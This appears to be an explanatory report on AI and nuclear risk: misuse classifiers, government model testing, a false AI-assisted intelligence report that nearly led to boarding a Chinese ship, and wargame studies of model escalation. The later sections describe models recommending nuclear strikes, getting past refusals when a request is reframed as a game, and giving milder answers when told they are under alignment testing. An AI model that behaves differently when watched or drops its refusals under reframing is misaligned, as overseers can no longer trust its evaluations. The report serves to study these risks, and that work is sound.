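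The mix was also nothing like real life, where almost everyone who asks about nuclear weapons is a student, a journalist or someone who has just watched a film. Suppose Claude has a million conversations about nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of the attempts will flag 95 of them and miss five. The number of false alarms depends on the false-alarm rate:

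| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real attempts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | about 49% |

If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then even with only one false alarm per 1,000 harmless conversations, more than nine in ten alarms will be false. To show with reasonable confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.01%, Anthropic would need about 30,000 harmless test conversations with no false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

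The classifier is useful despite its false alarms because it narrows a million conversations to a number that people or other software can review. If a second check dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the first row and kept 90 of the 95 real cases, reviewers would have about 190 conversations to read, almost half of them real. The harm to innocent users depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. A user may never notice an extra review, but a blocked answer could stop an engineering student from finishing an assignment.

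### What happened with real users

Anthropic tested the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about them as attempts at misuse. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as discussion of current events. Real traffic was therefore a better test than the artificial prompts, which had suggested that such mistakes would not happen.

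The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that it was running. This is useful evidence because the testers could not tailor their prompts to trigger or evade it. But they were not experts from a weapons programme trying to hide their aims, who might split a project into dozens of routine engineering questions.

Anthropic wrote that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic, but it gave no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of flags, and it did not report catching a genuine attempt. Nobody can calculate the detection rate on real traffic, because a company does not know how many attempts it missed. Anthropic could publish the number of flags and the share that reviewers dismissed, so that readers could replace the invented figures in the table with real ones.

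If the classifier scans only a tenth of all conversations, it will miss about nine in ten one-off attempts, however accurate it is. Anthropic has not said what percentage it scans. Its biological classifiers had a serious gap in coverage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. That was eleven months after Anthropic first released models with those safeguards, and about 50,000 people had access during that time.

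Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse groups the activity the company stopped over roughly the previous nine months into seven areas, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. This absence is weak evidence that the danger is small. Perhaps nobody made a serious attempt, but the classifier may have missed one, or Anthropic may have reported one only to the government.

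### What the laboratories publish

The September 2026 system card lists tests for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August risk assessment by the blogger thezvi, lists biological weapons, chemical weapons, AI autonomy and automated AI research among the risks it covers, but not nuclear weapons.

In May 2025, Anthropic's safety policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in February 2026, names only chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear work might still fall under another threshold, for models that greatly speed up research in areas such as energy or weapons development, but for now Anthropic applies that threshold only to AI research, which it finds easier to measure.

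Anthropic may have left nuclear weapons out because it cannot judge by itself whether a model has crossed a nuclear threshold. It may also think the risk is low because fissile material is hard to get. In either case, the NNSA could still be testing models without this appearing in a system card.

OpenAI has explained the problem more openly. In system cards from around the start of 2025, it reported testing its models on unclassified nuclear questions. It said that without classified information or cleared staff it could assess some critical steps only to a limited extent, and that a full assessment would require the government's help. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* then moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it formally tracks to a list of subjects for further research. Google DeepMind kept nuclear weapons in its framework in 2025, but in a single category with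 chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so Google's overall verdict on that category did not show how the models did on nuclear questions.

Outside reviewers are not much better placed. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how transparent and verifiable the system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but does not test the models. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, and requires it when a report on a highly capable model has major redactions. Even then, Anthropic could withhold anything the law forbids it to share, including Restricted Data if the reviewer had no clearance.

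### Government testing in 2026

The US government has wanted to do more of this testing itself since at least October 2024. That month, President Biden told the Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA, to develop a way to quickly test AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, using both classified and unclassified tests.

By August 2026 the NSA had a key role in a new voluntary government programme for testing AI models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was also working with AI companies on safety measures it kept secret, and that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". It is unclear whether either effort covers nuclear knowledge.

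The NSA is an odd choice if nuclear weapons are the main concern, because its expertise is in codes and computer networks. The NNSA's weapons laboratories would still have to judge the models' answers.

A classified programme could test models thoroughly without giving the public any evidence to assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the federation in 1945, which gives it some standing on this subject. The paper's principle is hardest to apply to tests of models' nuclear-weapons knowledge, because much of the evidence is dangerous to publish.

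### Whether any of this matters

Critics doubt that a chatbot's knowledge makes much difference. The basic science is about 80 years old, and North Korea built nuclear weapons without a chatbot, as WIRED points out. Phillips and the Livermore physicists made substantial progress on weapon designs using libraries. They lacked fissile material and the industry to produce it, which no AI model supplies.

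The history can also support the opposite conclusion. The Livermore physicists had doctorates and took nearly three years. If a model let people with less training do the same work in a few months, more groups could attempt it, provided they had the material.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has made the more technical objection that a model that never saw sensitive nuclear data in training has little to reveal. A reassuring test may therefore show only that the data was missing, not that the testers asked the right questions, and a classifier based on their work could miss whatever they missed. This is a good reason not to treat the partnership as proof of safety. It is a weaker reason to think there is nothing to find, because in the Progressive case a writer had assembled secrets from harmless pieces. A model that reasons well might do the same, and models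 have become much better at physics since the NNSA tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The announcement also benefited Anthropic by presenting Claude as powerful enough to need nuclear safeguards and the company as responsible enough to build them. In a later statement about working with the Department of Energy on scientific research, Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects and proposed further ones. A commercial motive does not make the test results false, and the NNSA could contradict them if they were. But the NNSA also benefits, because the partnership gives it a role in a new and well-funded field. The partners' favourable account is therefore weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

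The strongest argument for taking nuclear uplift seriously is that AI could help state programmes. A state programme already has money, engineers and factories, but it loses years to faulty equipment, bad welds and parts that fail inspection. A model that is good at ordinary engineering could shorten some of those delays without revealing any secrets. To take invented figures, suppose a hidden programme needs ten years and foreign intelligence has a 15% chance of discovering it each year. The programme has about a 20% chance of finishing undetected (0.85 to the power of 10). If AI cuts the work to eight years, the chance rises to 27%. Even a modest saving of time could therefore matter to the countries trying to stop the programme.

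Tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing and can't fully write down, partly determines how modest the saving would be. Sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend heavily on it. If they are right, a model trained mostly on text will lack much of the knowledge a programme needs. It could still help an engineer interpret a failed test, and engineers gain some of their tacit knowledge by doing this.

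This argument supports testing much more than it supports the classifier. A state that wanted help with a weapon could use a model that anyone can download, or a stolen one without its safeguards, and no American company would see the conversation. The state could also ask Claude about pumps, metals and control software, in questions that need not look nuclear. The classifier is better suited to catching amateurs, who are already held back by a lack of fissile material.

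To assess the risk from states, governments mainly need to know how much time a given model would save a weapons programme. The NNSA could say publicly whether the newest models give more help than a good technical library, without publishing any of the answers. A "no" would reassure the public and do little harm, but from a "yes" every weapons programme would learn which model to get hold of. Officials therefore have a sensible reason to stay silent, and if they never answer, the public can't infer anything from their silence.

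## The false report of nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship

The NNSA tests models for accurate knowledge of nuclear weapons, but a model's mistakes about nuclear matters can also be dangerous. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people.

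### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, which directs American special forces in Asia and the Pacific. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts the steps CNN described. The analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a formal intelligence report, which went out across the military.

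Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that an AI chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the operation.

It is unclear whether "just before" means ten minutes or half a day, or whether a commander had already approved the boarding. The preparations were not necessarily reckless. If a suspicious ship may soon reach port, it makes sense to get a boarding team ready while someone else checks the intelligence, as long as the check is finished before the team boards.

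CNN could not establish whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), a Global Times article. If it was an ordinary commercial chatbot, the analyst sent classified intercepts to a company's servers, where a spy inside the company might have been able to read them.

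A government AI system seems more likely, because analysts who handle secrets already had access to such systems. Anthropic's Claude had been available for secret work through the software company Palantir since November 2024. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and others on its classified networks, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. None of this connects a particular company to the false report.

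The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that older, lower-end chatbots are particularly prone to false results. We don't know which system was involved, so we can't tell whether a better model would have avoided this false result.

### The chatbot's mistake and the human ones

Some accounts call the error a hallucination, which usually means that a model made something up. The chatbot may have done that, or it may have misread a real entry on the manifest. Pumps, valves and special metals can have both civilian and nuclear uses, and a cargo list may describe them in only a few words. The intelligence about the manifest could also have been wrong before the analyst entered it, though this fits less well with CNN's statement that the chatbot misidentified the material.

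CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to tell which of these explanations is right. The remedies differ, because anyone with the manifest could catch an invented entry, while recognizing a misread one might take an expert in nuclear trade.

The summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification of the cargo to the analyst and does not mention the chatbot. This is partly fair, since an analyst is responsible for a report whatever tools went into it. But the chatbot misidentified the cargo first, and the analyst erred by passing that on.

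The analyst evidently did not check the answer well enough, and it is unclear whether anyone else reviewed the report before it went out. American intelligence standards already require analysts to describe their sources and explain their uncertainty, so the report should have made clear that the identification came from a chatbot. Officials seem to have learned this only when they investigated, so the report probably did not say so prominently.

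Using AI a second time made the problem worse, because it put a doubtful answer in the format of a conventional intelligence report without adding any evidence about the cargo. The ship was in the Middle East, where a different command runs American operations, so many of the people who acted on the report had probably never dealt with the analyst and had little to judge the report by except its text.

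CNN also found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under different safety rules, with no single standard for verifying the results. A common standard would help only if there were enough people to apply it, and if an analyst with a chatbot can write five reports in the time one used to take, there are five times as many to check. Shanahan, who has worked on military AI, described targeting as a neglected career field and recalled that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports his view that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

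A closer look at the intelligence before the boarding caught the error. Whether the military always does such a review at that stage matters more for judging its safeguards than how the chatbot went wrong. A routine review would have caught the error late but by design, whereas if one official happened to be suspicious, a similar report could get through next time. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* confuses who found the error by crediting a special operations analyst. In CNN's account, other officials found it while examining the analyst's report.

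### What the four sources support

All four sources described plans to intercept the ship, but fewer of them supported the more dramatic details. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage in which CNN separates them:

| Claim | Support in CNN's account |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
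| Military planes were in the air | One of those two and one other |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| An operation could have led to armed conflict | The reporters' own statement, with no source |

Three different people therefore described the final preparations. The Jerusalem Post attributed the detail about the planes to "the two other sources", which makes it sound as if all four sources had described the preparations.

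The evidence grade is anonymous sources, and this account is fairly good for that grade because it includes the name of a command and a specific sequence of events that the Pentagon could check against its records. But the four people may all have heard about the incident from the same internal review, which would make them closer to one source than four. They may also have wanted to slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI, or to draw attention to the issue before President Xi's visit to Washington the following week, though neither motive would make the story false.

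The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Their silence is weak evidence for or against the story, because officials often refuse to discuss classified operations. Schuler, The Straits Times and The Jerusalem Post all credit CNN for the story, so they don't independently confirm it.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, soon asked for an investigation. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes their letter to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the facts. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, may well be able to learn more than CNN did, but the letter does not confirm the story. It cites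 "a public report" and refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination". A published finding by an inspector general would provide an official statement as evidence.

The senators also criticised the government for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 directive ordering the Department of Energy to develop nuclear-risk tests for AI models. They asked about a second reported failure, in which an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data during an American strike in Minab, Iran. The two failures need different fixes, because a model that doesn't invent facts can still give wrong answers if its data is old.

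The letter also asked whether there had been other serious failures that the public had not heard about. According to a newsletter that Sommer (2026) reposted, one source told CNN that such hallucinations were not isolated in the intelligence agencies. If so, the public may have learned about this error only because it got as far as a boarding party.

### "Almost started a war"

CNN called the incident a "close call" in its headline, and The Straits Times and The Maritime Executive said that the US had almost boarded a ship. Other outlets went further. Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, wrote that the US "nearly attacked" the vessel, and the newsletter that Sommer reposted described the boarding as "a military strike". Campbell's summary also changed CNN's "components of a nuclear weapons program", which could include a part for a uranium plant,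 to "nuclear weapon components", which suggests part of a bomb.

*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) credited the words "almost started a war" to "insiders", although they came from one source. The headline also blamed Hegseth's strategy, released in January, which aims to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. That link is an inference, because CNN did not establish which chatbot the analyst used. The timing does fit, and a strategy that promises to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" may well encourage people to skip checks.

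Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, wrote that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species".

The evidence supports the claim that American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship. For a war to follow, the boarding would have had to go ahead and either turn violent or lead China to respond with force, and both governments would then have had to keep escalating. Extinction would have required an exceptionally destructive nuclear war.

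A boarding alone would probably not have been enough to start a war. The law of naval warfare allows a country at war to stop and search neutral merchant ships for goods bound for its enemy. The Wall Street Journal reported that American special forces boarded a ship travelling from China to Iran in November 2025, took some of its cargo and let it continue, which did not lead to a war.

The closest precedent is a 1993 mistake that involved no chatbot. The US accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals. The US refused to apologise, and many people in China still remember the affair as a humiliation, but it did not lead to fighting.

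These precedents don't show that the 2026 operation would have been safe. American forces were already fighting a war nearby, and an armed boarding can go wrong if a frightened crew resists. Suppose, for illustration, that the boarding had a one in ten chance of causing a deadly clash, and that a clash had a one in ten chance of leading to war. The risk of war would then have been 1%. That would be an appalling risk for a cargo error to create between nuclear powers, but it would be too low to say that the error almost caused a war.

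### How a nuclear suspicion can lead to force

A commander can act on weaker evidence for a nuclear claim than for other claims, because ignoring a true one could do so much harm. Suppose p is the chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components, L is the harm from letting them through, and C is the harm from boarding an innocent ship. Boarding looks worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p being greater than C ÷ (C + L). If the two harms are equal, the commander should want more than a 50% chance that the claim is true. If letting the components through would be nine times as bad as boarding an innocent ship, anything over 10% is enough.

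At that threshold, up to nine boardings in ten would find nothing. A commander might knowingly accept this, but only if the analyst is honest about the uncertainty. An analyst who presents a chatbot's guess as an established finding takes that choice away, and might make a 2% suspicion look like a 90% one.

Misidentified components have helped cause a war before, without AI. In 2002 the CIA judged that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for enriching uranium, and the US government used this claim to argue for the invasion. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and investigators later agreed. The main intelligence estimate recorded the experts' doubts, so a careful reader could see them, but a single chatbot answer in a standard format might give no sign that anyone could disagree.

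In 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in a decision to launch nuclear weapons. The agreement would not have prevented the ship incident, because no launch system was involved and people made every decision to act. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI can still give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on. Because cargo ships are slow, officials probably had at least a few hours to check what this one was carrying, but they would have only minutes to check a warning of incoming missiles.

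## AI in nuclear crises and command systems

Researchers study how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis by having language models play national leaders. In the best-known experiment, from King's College London, the models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, though that result depends heavily on the rules of the game. Most nuclear powers have promised not to let AI decide on a launch. AI is more likely to influence what leaders believe during a crisis than to make that decision, and the promises mostly don't cover this influence.

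### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. The two countries loosely resemble the US and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other has 347 warheads and a much larger army.

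Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but hid the values from the models. The side with the more forceful action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

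Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had to finish within 12 to 20 turns. Payne also added accidents. When a model chose a nuclear action, even a threat, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with an action up to three steps more extreme. The opponent could not tell that this had happened.

Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, were used in 95% of the games. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's cities. The table counts both sides when a model played itself, so each model appears 14 times.

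| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached "tactical use" | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |

Claude escalated steadily but always stopped short of all-out war. GPT-5.2 was restrained unless it faced a deadline, when it became highly aggressive. Gemini was the hardest to predict, since its actions matched its signals only half the time, and it was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice because the accident rule escalated its choice, which was a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

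No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear use rarely made the other side back down, with only 4 of 28 cases by one of Payne's counts.

### What the 95% counts

The 95% figure probably overstates actual nuclear use. Payne counts every action with a value of 450 or more, and two of those are only threats: aiming at cities while demanding surrender, and issuing a final warning. He mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the true share would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%. Some of the remaining cases may have been accidents.

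King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to threats instead. Both sides did make nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of games, so the paper has two different findings with the same figure.

Counting nuclear use per game also makes it sound more routine than it was. The average game had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games of that length would be expected to include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). Payne's counts imply that at most about 11% of all choices in the tournament were at the level of tactical nuclear use or above.

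Twenty-one games is also a small sample for comparing models. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six wins came in games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. That suggests deadlines mattered, but Payne compared the models in dozens of ways, and a few such patterns would occur by chance. Payne also acknowledges that the deadline games used different scenarios, so something other than the deadlines may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

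### How much the rules matter

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. A side that conceded lost ground to any opponent that did not, and all-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. One scenario included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". It is therefore not very surprising that the models never conceded, although they also used nuclear weapons in scenarios without such instructions.

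*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at the Livermore weapons laboratory, describes a war game about a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. The AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

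This suggests that the instruction to win matters more than anything in the models' character. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they note that their game, unlike Payne's, also had no fixed list of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, changing the aims and the format separately, which would be an inexpensive way to find out which of the two matters more.

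*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Models learn about nuclear strategy from public writing, which is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained only on the public material would get a distorted picture. Both explanations could be true, since a goal of winning may bring out what the model has learned from those texts.

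The 2024 study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues that started much of this research had less extreme results. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, control of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each simulation used one model for all eight countries, which chose from 27 actions. The researchers ran each of three scenarios ten times per model. Every model tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, but nuclear use was rare. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback, performed worst.

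*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of this experiment with a small model from Mistral. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature.

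That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment covered only one small model in one scenario, with ten runs per setting. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt, but the ten original runs had included only about six in total. If fewer than 50 words can make a model less likely to escalate, a careless or aggressive instruction can presumably make it more likely to, and a staff officer under pressure might well write one.

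### Answers without a game

The largest recent test involves no competition. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and asked eight models to recommend an action from a short list. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

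In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Threats of nuclear use were more common, at 8–22% depending on the model. These figures are far more reassuring than Payne's, but by the arithmetic above, even a 2% rate adds up over a long crisis.

The inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that asking again might produce different advice.

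The models' choices also varied by country. They chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and presented a nuclear strike as a possibility had less effect, raising the rate by at most about eight percentage points.

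### Models that know it is a game

A model may escalate because it recognises that it is in a game and plays to win, as a person would. The models Payne tested had good clues that they were in a game, such as numbered turns, and Claude once justified a bold move by noting that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

A model can also lose its reluctance when it recognises that it is playing a game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models whether a nuclear-armed country should destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. Several refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the choice as a move in an academic game. All nine then took part, and GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version.

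Touchent's other results show that such numbers can change greatly with the language of the prompt or of the model's reasoning, even when the strategic situation is the same. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the rate for the English prompt to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese lowered it to 37%.

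Models give less warlike answers when they are told that they are being tested for safety. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 21, but it fell to 7 when the prompt began by saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The rating fell for all 20 models. An obvious safety test may therefore understate how dangerous a model would be in real use, while a game may overstate it.

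### Simulated leaders and real advisers

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show that the models are more aggressive than people would be under the same rules. People have used nuclear weapons in wargames, although no leader has used them in war since 1945. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, an American wargame from 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Human players know that nobody will die, and they tend to want something to happen.

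A wargame's format may affect its outcome as much as the player does. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study which found that heavily computerised wargames led to nuclear use more often. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes how abstract games hide the harm a decision would do to people, which is a possible reason. Payne's game is very abstract and represents territory as a single number.

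The best direct comparison of language models with national security experts is still a study by Lamparth and colleagues, which gave both groups the same US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. But the scenario had no nuclear options, and the models are now old.

The most important gap is between a model that plays president and one that advises a president's staff. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), adding that models already advise human strategists. An advisory model might summarise reports or suggest options, and an officer could reject them all. To measure the danger, researchers would have to give human teams the same crisis with and without the AI's advice and compare their decisions. None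 of the experiments above did this. Armed forces also classify most of the real tools, which makes them hard to copy.

### Where AI enters nuclear systems

AI could affect a nuclear decision at four main points, and language models are only part of the story.

One possible use of AI in nuclear command systems is early warning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars then track the missile. Software has filtered these signals for decades, and machine learning could help distinguish a launch from a fire or a reflection. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Better software might have avoided this error, but it might also make new errors that look more convincing.

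AI also helps with intelligence before and during a crisis. It can search satellite images for mobile launchers, translate intercepts and combine reports. It can also make mistakes in this work, as in the case of the Chinese ship. If AI became good enough at finding hidden missiles, it could threaten a country's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Planning software can match weapons to targets and revise the plan as forces move. Decision-support software sets out options for a commander and predicts how an enemy would respond to each. The wargame experiments provide evidence mainly about decision support, and very little about software that reads radar signals.

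The extent of AI use in nuclear command systems is mostly secret. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Isabelle Williams argues that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise. She lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, but she does not name a particular system, and her examples come from conventional fighting in Ukraine and Iran. Her claim is plausible and fits with Cotton's remarks, but outsiders cannot check it.

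### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Governments usually respond to worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve any launch. Williams thinks human approval is necessary but insufficient. A leader who relies on an AI system's assessment may have no independent way to judge it. AI could also speed up a crisis so much that people have to depend on AI to keep up.

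A similar case has already occurred in conventional warfare. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The human operators in the loop had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and almost all their information came from the system.

AI can also weaken a safeguard without removing anyone's authority. American early warning relies on two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. If each gave a convincing false alarm on one day in 1,000, independently of the other, both would do so on the same day once in a million days. But suppose a single AI system interpreted both, and on one day in 10,000 it made an error that showed the officer on duty an attack on both. False double alarms would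 then be about 100 times more common.

AI could also give leaders more time to think by sorting signals in seconds. This is the best argument for using it in warning systems, because a president may have ten minutes or less to decide. But an adversary's forces would speed up too, and officials might use the extra minutes to wait for more AI assessments instead of checking the first one.

Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed country carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are independent, periodic examinations of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The US completed one in 1992, led by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in 2021. AI undermines some of the assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumption that engineers can test a system thoroughly and that it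 will then behave as designed.

A useful review would have to cover more than who can authorise a launch. Reviewers could trace each piece of information that reaches a leader and mark where an AI system has selected or interpreted it. They could also ask an advisory model the same question many times in different words, since a single answer reveals little. They would need to repeat the tests after every update, because Jensen and colleagues' results apply only to the versions they tested.

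The proposal's main weakness is secrecy, because the public and other countries would probably never see the findings. But a government can benefit from a review without trusting its rivals, because the review could show whether its own warning system is likely to give a false alarm.

### What the US and China have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

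When President Biden met President Xi in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's written account. China's account included the same point. The joint commitment was not a treaty and had no means of verification.

The evidence for the next agreement is weaker. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. After returning from the talks, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China did say in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control"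 (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), but that is a general principle rather than a military commitment.

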